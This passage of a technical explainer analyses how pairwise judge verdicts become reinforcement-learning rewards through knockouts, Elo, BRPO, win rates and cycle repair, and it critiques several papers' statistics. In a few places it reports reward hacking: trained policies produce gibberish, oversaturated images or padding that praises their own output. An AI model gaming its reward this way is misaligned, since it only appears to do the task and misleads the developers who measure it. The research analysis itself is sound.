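| D | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

With the second draw, the policy learns to favour C over B, even though the judge made no mistakes. A random draw pairs A and B in the first round one time in three. ArenaRL, covered in a later section, reduces this problem by seeding the bracket to keep the responses likely to be best apart in the early rounds.

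If the only aim is to find one good answer, the other responses don't need to be ranked. A knockout among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons, far fewer than a round robin when the group is large. With 32 responses, it takes 31 comparisons instead of 496.

When a knockout is used to select the best response, one wrong verdict can eliminate it. A response must win five rounds to come first among 32. If the judge picked the better response 80% of the time in every match, independently, the best one would win the tournament only 33% of the time. In practice the odds of finding a correct answer are better, because large differences in quality are easier to judge and several of the 32 responses may be correct.

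### Majority voting over verdicts

Majority voting makes a wrong verdict less likely by running the judge several times on the same pair and taking the most common verdict. The judge samples its text with some randomness, so its reasoning differs between runs and sometimes leads to a different verdict. With five votes, a 3–2 split decides the match the same way as 5–0.

Taking five votes instead of one raised the 7B judge's accuracy only from 70.3% to 72.4%, and the 32B judge's from 80.7% to 81.7%, according to the *Reward Reasoning Model* page on Hugging Face. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (difficult science questions). If the votes had been independent, five of them would have raised accuracy to about 84% for the 7B judge and 95% for the 32B judge.

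The small gains suggest that most errors are systematic. On some pairs the judge makes the same mistake in most runs, so voting does not correct it. Position bias is one possible cause, since repeating a comparison in the same order repeats any preference for the first response. Splitting the votes between the two orders would help cancel this bias, although an even number of votes can end in a tie.

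Majority voting also discards the size of the majority. A 5–0 result might indicate a clearer difference than 3–2, but both count as one win. Elo can accept fractional results (Zhao and colleagues count a tie as 0.5), so a developer could use the share of votes for A as S(A). That share would still measure how consistently the judge prefers a response, which may differ from how much better the response is.

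Voting multiplies the number of judge calls. With five votes per match, a knockout among eight responses takes 35 calls instead of 7, and a round robin takes 140 instead of 28.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Guo and colleagues tested the knockout by giving the judge 32 answers to each question and checking whether the winner was correct. RRM-32B chose a correct answer for 77.4% of the questions, compared with 55.8% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model that picks the answer with the highest score.

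Much of this lead probably comes from the judge rather than the knockout. In the pairwise test on questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, RRM-32B picked the better answer 80.7% of the time, while the scalar Skywork model ranked it higher only 48.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Skywork is therefore a weak baseline for any selection method.

A separate experiment compared the two conversions using the same RRM judges. For each MATH question, a 7-billion-parameter math model wrote eight answers, and the judge chose one by knockout or by the highest Elo rating. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct. In the versions with voting, the judge compared each pair eight times.

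| Judge | Knockout | Elo | Knockout with voting | Elo with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| RRM-32B | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%, because the remaining questions had no correct answer among the eight. Picking the most common final answer without a judge reached 86.8%. Both conversions captured a good part of the possible gain, and RRM-32B came close to the limit.

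Elo leads in all four comparisons, but for both judges by only 0.3 points without voting and 0.1 points with it. How much a 0.3-point lead matters depends on the size of the test. It would be 15 questions on the full MATH test set of 5,000. Scores such as 88.5% can't come from a single run on the common 500-question subset, where each question is worth 0.2 points.

Both methods choose from the same eight answers, so their scores differ only because of questions where one method succeeds and the other fails. If there were 100 such questions, a 15-question lead would mean a split of about 57 to 42, which could easily arise by chance. The lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were fewer than about 60 such questions. Guo and colleagues don't report how many there were, and the four comparisons share questions, so their agreement adds little evidence. The results give no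 firm reason to prefer Elo for selection, especially as a knockout among eight answers needs only 7 comparisons, while a full round robin needs 28.

The comparison also can't show which conversion is better for GRPO, because selection depends only on the top-ranked response, while GRPO uses the rewards of all eight.

### Training a policy with Elo rewards

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on questions from WebInstruct, without their reference answers. The policy wrote eight responses to each question. RRM-32B compared each response with four randomly drawn opponents, judging 32 matches per question. Each response's Elo rating became its reward.

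A group of eight responses has only 28 distinct pairs, so 32 matches are more than a full round robin needs, but the random draw still misses some pairs. If each response draws four different opponents out of seven, the chance that neither member of a pair draws the other is (3/7)², or about 18%. On average, about 23 pairs meet, 9 of them twice, and 5 don't meet. Judging every pair once would cover all 28 with four fewer calls.

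The repeated matches could be useful if the second match presented the responses in the opposite order. Merging the repeats would reduce the number of calls to about 23. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they treated repeats in this run, and their published example code judges only one pair. Their Hugging Face release contains the two judges but no datasets.

The random draw also gives responses different numbers of matches. If repeats count separately, a response plays eight matches on average, but it can play as few as four or as many as 11. Suppose K is 32 and all opponents are rated 1500. A response that wins all six of its matches gains 86 points, while one that wins nine out of ten gains at least 99. The undefeated response gets the lower reward because it played fewer matches. Using the share of matches won would avoid this problem, but some responses would still face stronger opponents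 than others. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model for this reason, as a later section explains.

The judge averages 848 tokens per verdict on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. At that length, 32 matches would take about 27,000 tokens for a single question, before any majority voting.

The policy's accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro rose steadily during training, which is evidence that a pairwise judge can improve a policy through Elo rewards without an answer key. But the written account of the run compares the policy only with its own earlier accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the policy would have improved with a scalar reward model. In their slides, the researchers claim "higher and more stable gains" than with Skywork scalar reward models, without stating the size of the difference.

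Shorter responses, rather than better reasoning, could also explain some or all of the gains. The tests limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, and a reasoning model may reach that limit before it gives an answer, so a policy that only learned to finish sooner could score higher. A control run with another reward and a record of response lengths would both help separate these effects.

The run also includes no comparison between Elo ratings and win rates or any other conversion, so the Elo formula's contribution is unknown. In the *IRPM* experiment described earlier, a policy trained with RRM-32B did worse than one trained with pointwise scores, but the two judges were trained on different data.

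Guo and colleagues also trained a policy without converting the verdicts into rewards, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, so nobody has to score each response or decide how far apart the two should be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs for 80,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of challenging instructions. Its score rose from 18.3 to 55.4 when RRM-32B chose the better responses, and to 51.9 when GPT-4o did. The 95% confidence intervals for the two trained policies overlap, so the lead over GPT-4o is uncertain, but the gain over the original model is far too large to be chance, which shows that RRM-32B's verdicts were useful for training here.

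## Writing-Zero and comparison with one response from the group

Guo and colleagues used 32 comparisons to rate eight responses. Comparing one response with each of the other seven would take only seven comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training algorithm called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). The algorithm is meant for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, where there is no answer key and policies often learn to exploit scalar reward models.

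### How BRPO assigns rewards

For each prompt, the policy writes N responses and the program picks one of them at random as the reference. The pairwise judge then compares the other responses with the reference, giving a score to each response in the pair. The rule for response i is

advantage(i) = +1 if Sᵢ > S_ref in every vote, and −1 otherwise

where Sᵢ is the score of the response and S_ref is the score of the reference in the same comparison. With one vote per pair, a group takes N − 1 judge calls. With several votes, a response must win all of them, so a tie or a split vote counts as a loss. A narrow win earns as much as a wide one.

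BRPO uses these values directly as advantages, whereas GRPO first subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The table applies the rule to the four responses from the earlier example, with a judge that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. Jia and colleagues don't specify an advantage for the reference, so its value of 0 in the table is an assumption.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Sum |
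|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

When B is the reference, A wins, while C and D lose. When A is the reference, the other three lose, so training pushes B down as hard as D, even though B is the second-best response.

BRPO filters out such one-sided results by discarding a prompt if the absolute value of the sum of its advantages is more than 0.6N. In the example, this removes the prompt whenever A or D is the reference. Jia and colleagues were concerned that an unusually good or bad reference would give nearly every response the same advantage, and that the policy might overfit to a superficial feature of the reference that the judge reacts to too strongly.

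In a group of 16 that the judge ranks consistently, the filter discards the prompt if the reference is one of the three best or three worst responses. That happens in 6 draws out of 16, and the judge calls made for those prompts are wasted. The filter also fixes only part of the problem. If the reference is the fourth-best response, the filter keeps the prompt, and the fifth-best response gets the same −1 as the worst.

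### Why the advantages average to zero

Let v(i, j) be the advantage of response i when j is the reference. It is +1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if the judge prefers j, and 0 if i and j are the same response. Every response is equally likely to be the reference, so the expected advantage of i is

E[advantage(i)] = (1/N) × Σⱼ v(i, j) = (winsᵢ − lossesᵢ) / N = ((N − 1) / N) × (2wᵢ − 1)

where wᵢ is the win rate that i would have if the judge compared it with every other response. B would win two of its three comparisons, so its expected advantage is 3/4 × (4/3 − 1) = 0.25, as in the table. BRPO therefore gives a noisy estimate of the win rates from a full round robin, the subject of the next section, using N − 1 comparisons instead of N(N − 1)/2.

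The expected advantages of all the responses sum to zero. The sum includes each pair twice, as v(i, j) and v(j, i), and these cancel because a win for one response is a loss for the other. Jia and colleagues give this as the reason BRPO needs no normalization. But the sum is zero only on average over the draws, and for any single draw in the example it is −3, −1, 1 or 3.

The cancellation also requires that every comparison has a winner and that the winner doesn't depend on which response is the reference. A tie breaks the cancellation because the rule gives −1 whichever response is the reference. If a share t of the comparisons end in ties or split votes, the average advantage is −t instead of zero. Position bias can also shift the average, for example if the reference always appears second and the judge tends to favour the first response.

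### What a single reference costs

B's advantage across the four possible references is −1, 0, +1 and +1. The average of 0.25 is right, but the standard deviation is 0.83, so one draw gives a poor estimate of how good B is.

Much of this variation comes from leaving out GRPO's first step, which subtracts the group's mean. With that step, the same verdicts would give B advantages of −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is the same, but their standard deviation is only 0.35. The subtraction needs no extra judge calls. The filter already removes the most one-sided draws, so the practical benefit would be smaller. Still, zero expectation is a weak argument against normalization, because subtracting the mean also reduces noise.

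In larger groups, the middle responses have the least reliable advantages. The sixth-best of 16 responses beats ten of the others and loses to five. If the reward were wins minus losses divided by comparisons, a round robin would always give it (10 − 5)/15, or about 0.33. BRPO gives it −1 in a third of the draws that pick another response as the reference.

A larger group doesn't solve this, because each response is still in only one comparison and all the comparisons share one reference. A larger group does help ordinary GRPO, where each response has its own reward. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's update is an average over all pairs of responses in the group. As the group grows, the update's error approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward. BRPO's update would still depend on which response happened to be the reference,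 and only averaging over more prompts or references would remove that variation.

*ViRA* proves that when a visual agent makes a group of attempts at a task, averaging over all combinations of those attempts never gives a noisier update than using one fixed pairing. The same reasoning applies here because the round-robin result is the average of BRPO's results over all possible references.

The theorem excludes pairings chosen after seeing the outcomes, because they change what the method estimates. BRPO's filter selects pairings in this way. In the consistently ranked group of 16, only references ranked fourth to thirteenth pass the filter. The three best responses beat all of these, so they always get +1 in the prompts that remain, and the reward does not favor the best response over the third-best.

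The noise slows the policy's learning, since it needs more prompts before the random errors average out. That may be acceptable when judging takes up most of the training compute. With groups of 16, a round robin takes 120 comparisons for one prompt, while BRPO can cover eight prompts with the same number. The policy must then write eight times as many responses, so the better choice depends on how much compute writing takes relative to judging.

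With only one reference, the judge also never compares the other responses with each other, so its verdicts can't form a cycle. Any inconsistency in its preferences goes undetected and makes the rewards depend more on which response is drawn as the reference.

### A reference that improves with the policy

Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from an earlier round of training as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon produce better responses. For example, if each new response has a 95% chance of beating the old reference, there is a 44% chance that every response in a group of 16 wins, and the verdicts would then show no difference between them.

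A reference from the current group improves along with the policy. The same policy wrote both responses, so each is equally likely to be better, however much the policy has improved. Wins and losses therefore stay roughly balanced, which is when a two-valued reward carries the most information. Later sections describe methods that take the reference from a frozen policy or from the current policy's most probable output.

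The disadvantage is that the rewards can't show whether the policy is getting better. If all four responses in the example improved or worsened equally, the verdicts and rewards would stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* makes the general point that win rates within a group sum to a constant, so one response's reward can rise only if another's falls.

Developers therefore lose a warning sign they have with a scalar reward model, where a rising reward alongside worsening text suggests that the policy is exploiting the model. With BRPO, the policy could drift towards a feature that the judge wrongly favours while its average reward stays near zero. Because tracking progress requires a separate measure, Jia and colleagues trained another scalar reward model on human preferences between earlier responses to their test prompts.

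### How the writing judge learned

The judge started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a language model without instruction training. For each pair, it writes criteria suited to the prompt, compares the responses on them, assigns weights and gives each response a score from 0 to 10.

Jia and colleagues had about 200,000 labelled pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. They used a scalar reward model to select about 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred response scored well and clearly higher than the other. Their judge therefore learned mainly from clear differences, as the IRPM judge did.

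Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the judge to imitate critiques written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, so they kept only pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders.

Writing-Zero then trained the judge with GRPO. The reward was 1 when the judge scored the preferred response at least 2 points higher, and proportionally less for a smaller lead, so half a point gave 0.25. A tie gave 0, and scoring the preferred response lower gave −1. The judge also received a separate reward for keeping both scores between 0 and 10. The main reward encourages a lead of at least 2 points, but BRPO later ignores the size of the lead.

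To reduce position bias, the researchers also reweighted the judge's advantages. If 60% of the verdicts in a batch favoured the first response, they multiplied the advantage of a correct verdict for the first response by 0.8 and that of a correct verdict for the second by 1.2. The overall share of verdicts favouring one position had already moved towards 50% during training, and the reweighting made it vary less between batches.

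Training ended early because the program was skipping more than 95% of pairs late in training. It skipped any pair on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong. The researchers think further training would have improved the judge.

| Judge or model | Creative writing | Everyday writing |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, trained on all 200,000 pairs | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Pairwise judge, one vote | 57.5% | 54.8% |
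| Pairwise judge, eight votes | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 46.8% |

The table shows accuracy on the researchers' own pairs. The pairwise judge is only slightly better than chance and clearly worse than the scalar reward model, which had far more training data. In the *RRC* experiment, however, the pairwise judge was more accurate than the scalar model.

### What happened to the policies

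Jia and colleagues trained two policies with BRPO. Writing-Zero started directly from Qwen3-32B-Base, and Writing-R1 started from Writing-SFT, an in-house model already fine-tuned to reason and follow instructions. For comparison, they trained the same two starting models with the scalar reward model and GRPO. They tested the trained models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 of their own prompts, where the reward model they had trained to track progress scored the responses.

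| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Scalar rewards, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-SFT | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Writing-SFT | Scalar rewards, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-SFT | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

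BRPO wins both comparisons on the in-house test and loses both on WritingBench. For the base model, the researchers attribute the conflict to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. Some responses from the policy trained on scalar rewards had turned into gibberish, yet that policy has the highest WritingBench score in the table. This is a good reason to distrust WritingBench here, but it also makes the benchmark weaker evidence for BRPO's own gains. Requiring a win in two votes instead of one barely changed Writing-Zero's scores, which rose to 8.35 and 3.86.

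Human evaluators compared Writing-R1 with other models on 166 prompts. Against Writing-SFT, they judged it better on 47, equal on 106 and worse on 13, which is strong evidence that BRPO improved the model. Against the version trained with scalar rewards, the counts were 28, 120 and 18. A lead this small could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for BRPO over scalar rewards is much weaker when training starts from a fine-tuned model.

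The clearest difference is in padding. Policies trained for creative writing often learn to add a passage explaining how well the text meets the request. These explanations made up about 22% of the average response from the base model trained on scalar rewards, about 10% for Writing-SFT and 4% for Writing-Zero. Writing-Zero's responses were also 31% shorter than those of the policy trained on scalar rewards.

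The experiments don't isolate the effect of BRPO's reward rule, because the compared runs also differ in the judge, its training data and the filter. A useful control would apply the rule to the scalar reward model, giving +1 to each response that scores higher than a random reference. If the gibberish and padding disappeared, the reward rule would be responsible rather than the pairwise judge.

### Graded comparisons with the reference

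*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the reference from the group but replaced the two-valued reward with a graded one. The judge, an unmodified Qwen3-235B model, lists the differences between the two responses and writes weighted criteria based on them. It then scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. If a response scores 1 on a criterion with 60% of the weight and −2 on one with 40%, its reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the prompt has requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, each one also raises or lowers the reward.

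The researchers trained the same policy on the same prompts with three kinds of reward. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when the judge scored each response alone, and 71.3 when it compared each response with the reference. The second and third runs used the same judge model and general principles, so comparing them is a better test of pairwise comparison than the Writing-Zero experiments. Much of the gain from scalar to pairwise rewards comes from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On the other four benchmarks, the pairwise run scored only about one point higher than the scalar run on average.

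This judge compares each pair in both orders and calls it a tie if the verdicts conflict. During policy training, the share of such pairs rose from about 30% to 45%, compared with 6 to 20% on the four public benchmarks of labelled pairs. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of responses from one policy. Under BRPO's original rule, where undecided comparisons count as losses, a 45% share would give an average advantage of −0.45. Responses that resemble the rest of the group would probably be penalized most, because they tie most often. *Writing-Zero* leaves open whether an inconsistent verdict should receive 0 or −1.

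## Win rates from all pairs, and what happens when verdicts form a cycle

BRPO's rewards average out to round-robin win rates over many random references, but a single reference gives a noisy estimate. Judging every pair gives the win rates directly, at the cost of more judge calls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained an image generator this way. The model produces N images for a prompt, a pairwise judge compares every pair, and the reward for image i is

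win rate(i) = wins of i / (N − 1)

The table shows the win rates and the resulting GRPO advantages for the four responses from the earlier example, with a judge that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to D.

| Response | Scalar score | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 7 | 0.73 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| C | 4 | −0.37 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −1.46 | 0 | −1.34 |

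A and B are close in quality, but the gap between their advantages grows from 0.37 to 0.89. The gap between B and C, which are further apart in quality, shrinks from 1.10 to 0.89. If the judge's verdicts are consistent and include no ties, every group of four gets these same four advantages, regardless of how much the responses differ.

### The "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking. When they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with the scalar reward model HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

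The researchers blame what they call an illusory advantage. Images for the same prompt look alike, so a scalar reward model gives them nearly equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the negligible gaps when it divides them by the scores' tiny standard deviation, s. In their derivation, the size of the policy update is proportional to 1/s.

The derivation does not account for the numerator shrinking along with s. If four images score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values that win rates produce. The researchers list the larger variance of win rates as a benefit, but GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation.

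Win rates can still help if they put the images in a better order. A score difference of a hundredth of a point may come from a bias in the reward model, such as one towards dark images, while a judge that compares both images may find a real difference. Win rates also limit the advantage of an image that scores far above the rest, because a large win counts the same as a narrow one.

### What the image experiments found

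The main runs used groups of eight images and the pairwise judge UnifiedReward-Think. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements in 600 prompts. They also used GenEval, an existing test of details such as the number, colour and position of objects.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
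|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge, 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.9 | 70.1 |

Win rates from the pairwise judge gave the best results on both benchmarks. The largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were in text rendering, from 34.4 to 47.1, and logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. The images also scored higher on three quality measures not used in training, so the gains don't appear to come from the kind of degradation seen with the scalar rewards.

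One of the runs separates the effect of win rates from that of the judge. Instead of using a pairwise judge, the researchers counted the image with the higher UnifiedReward score as the winner of each pair. This raised the UniGenBench result by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because converting the scores to win rates was enough to reduce the dark style substantially. But most of the benchmark gain came with the change of judge. The pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from UnifiedReward, so it may just be better at assessing images.

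The extra comparisons added little time. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 with groups of 16. A group of eight works out to 28 requests, one per pair, so the judge saw each pair in only one order and the method could not detect verdicts that depended on that order.

### When wider gaps help

The wider gap between A and B is useful if the judge correctly prefers A every time, because the policy gets a stronger signal about a real difference. But if some bias makes the judge consistently prefer B, the policy learns the wrong preference just as strongly.

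Between these extremes, random variation in the verdicts narrows the average gap. If the scores of 8 and 7 are Bradley-Terry strengths, the judge prefers A 73% of the time. The average gap in advantage is then (0.73 − 0.27) × 0.89, or about 0.41, close to the 0.37 from the scalar scores. The gap narrows only on average over many groups, because in any one group either A or B leads by the full 0.89.

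The risk is greatest when the responses are equally good but the judge must still pick a winner. If it decides all six pairs in a group of four by coin flips, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes form a complete ranking, with advantages running from 1.34 to −1.34. The advantages are never all zero, because six wins can't be split evenly among four responses. A pointwise judge that gave all four the same score would leave the policy unchanged.

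Random errors do tend to cancel over many prompts, which may explain why flipping 10% of the verdicts cost Pref-GRPO only 1.5 points on UniGenBench. If each verdict flips with a probability of 10%, a response with win rate w has an expected win rate of

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

On average, this shrinks the differences between win rates by the same factor, and GRPO undoes most of the shrinkage when it rescales the rewards. Rescaling would not remove a bias that always favours the same kind of image, and the experiment didn't test for one.

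### How one reversed verdict creates a cycle

Suppose the judge reverses one verdict in the four-response example, so that D beats A. A still beats B and C, B still beats C and D, and C still beats D. The verdicts now contain cycles. For example, A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A.

| Response | Wins, consistent judge | Advantage | Wins, D beats A | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.34 | 2 | 1 |
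| B | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1 |

The policy no longer learns to favour A over B or C over D, although the judge got both comparisons right. It still learns to favour A and B over C and D, so this one error weakens the signal without reversing any part of the ranking.

In a knockout with the same verdicts, the winner depends on the draw. If A meets D in the first round, A loses and B beats D in the final. With either of the other two draws, A wins the tournament.

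A reversed verdict between neighbours in the ranking would not create a cycle. If B beats A and the other verdicts stay the same, the judge has produced a consistent ranking of B, A, C, D, and B wrongly gets 1.34 while A gets 0.45. Checking for cycles therefore catches some of a judge's errors, mostly those between responses far apart in quality, but misses many between close ones.

The flipped-verdict experiment suggests that win rates can still work as rewards when there are many cycles. Even if the image judge's original verdicts contained no cycles, flipping 10% of them at random would create at least one in about 88% of groups of eight. The policy trained with these flips still did better than the policies trained on scalar scores.

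### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles in how GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged different language models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge compared a pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

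Their definition of non-transitivity includes both cycles and cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. The table gives the share of instructions with such a contradiction for four sets of three models. The columns without ties treat any average above 0.5 as a win, so nearly all the remaining contradictions are true cycles.

| Quality gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
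|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory verdicts most often when all three models were close in quality, which is the case most like policy training. Larger groups would also contain more cycles. A group of eight responses has 56 sets of three, so if 2.9% of sets were cyclic, each group would have an average of 1.6 cyclic sets.

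GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few true cycles even though it was the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined its verdicts once averaging removed most of the position bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested newer judges on RewardBench 2, with four responses per prompt. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle for 5.0% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 8.2%. These rates fit the earlier ones reasonably well. A group of four responses contains four sets of three, and one or two of those sets are cyclic whenever the group contains a cycle, so a 2.9% rate per set would put cycles in roughly 6 to 11% of groups.

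The wording of the judge's prompt also affected the rate of cycles. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four prompts. The prompt that told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt had the lowest rate, but also the lowest accuracy, at 76.8%. The prompt with the most cycles was the most accurate, at 85.7%.

These figures also suggest that most errors don't produce cycles. If a judge got 14% of all its verdicts wrong independently, about a third of groups of four would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. Errors that follow a consistent bias, or that swap two closely ranked responses, would produce fewer cycles than independent errors. The one-third estimate is rough because accuracy was measured only on pairs that included the best response.

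*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher non-transitivity figure of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses involved in at least one contradiction, rather than the share of comparisons or sets of three. It also depends heavily on ties. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

Suppose a judge compares four responses, and all its firm verdicts agree with the ranking A, B, C, D. It prefers A to C in both orders, but its verdicts on A and B and on B and C change with the order, so those two pairs count as ties. Yu and colleagues would count A, B and C as non-transitive, because two ties should imply a third. That makes 75% of the group non-transitive, even though it contains no true cycle. The 67.96% therefore measures how often contradictions or undecided pairs affect a response, and isn't comparable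 with the cycle rates above.

None of these papers tests a judge trained with reinforcement learning to compare responses, such as J1 or RRM. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Max to reason before giving its verdict, and Xu and colleagues tried the same with GPT-4-Turbo. Liu and colleagues told their judges to give a verdict without analysis, although some of those models can reason before they answer. The rates are a useful guide to how language models judge, but they may not apply to reasoning judges trained for the task.

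### Position bias, noise and real trade-offs

To find out how much of the problem comes from position bias, Xu and colleagues separated instructions where the verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same in both orders from those where at least one changed. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, its verdicts stayed the same on 217 instructions, and only one of these was non-transitive. At least one verdict changed on the other 588 instructions, and 67 of these were non-transitive. So 67 of the 68 contradictions involved at least one verdict that depended on position.

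This doesn't prove that position bias caused all the contradictions, because when two answers are close, verdicts are more likely to change and contradictions are also more likely for other reasons. Xu and colleagues conclude that inconsistent reasoning contributes too, since some contradictions remain even when no verdict changes. For the three closest models, though, this evidence comes from a single instruction.

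Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders of each pair reduced its non-transitivity by 17 to 44%, compared with judging each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest for the three closest models. Averaging over many instructions helps more. Preferences averaged across the whole benchmark showed no true cycles among 20 models. Policy training can't average over instructions this way, because its rewards compare individual responses to one prompt.

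Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions where all three verdicts held from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. Some of the increase in non-transitive cases may come from how the researchers counted ties. Written reasoning can push the probability of a verdict close to 0 or 1, so two conflicting verdicts average near 0.5. But non-transitive cases also doubled when counted without the tie range, from 23 to 47, so written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge more transitive.

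Some cycles may reflect real trade-offs. Suppose three essays rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on originality. A judge that prefers whichever essay is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. None of these verdicts is a mistake, and repeating each comparison with the essays in the opposite order won't remove the cycle.

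Each essay wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. That is sensible if the cycle reflects a real trade-off, but if it came from a random error, equal rewards would hide a real difference. Repeating the comparisons in both orders can help separate the two cases, because a cycle caused by noise should often disappear. Only one case in 217 was stable, which suggests that real trade-offs were rare with GPT-4-Turbo, at least among the cycles this test could identify.

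Yu and colleagues tried to make a judge more consistent by filtering its training data. They collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, ranked the responses within each contradictory set by their number of wins, and removed the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the filtered data scored 50.5% on their measure of non-transitivity, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. But agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

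### Repairing a cycle with "Voting with the Graph"

Liu and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and repair its verdicts before computing rewards. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair, and the program draws an arrow from each winner to each loser. A tie gets no arrow.
2. The program builds a ranking. It moves any response with no losses to the front and any response with no wins to the back, and repeats this with the remaining responses. If there are no such responses, it puts the one with the most wins minus losses next in line at the front.
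3. It removes every verdict that contradicts this ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the verdicts that remain.

The aim is to remove as few verdicts as possible. Finding the smallest set is hard in general, so the program uses this quick approximation of the Kemeny ranking, which a later section describes. The approximation takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight responses.

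The example where D beats A has two three-response cycles: A beats B, B beats D, D beats A; and A beats C, C beats D, D beats A. Both include D's win over A, so removing that verdict alone breaks both cycles and restores the full order A, B, C, D, where simple win rates had left A tied with B and C tied with D. The rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

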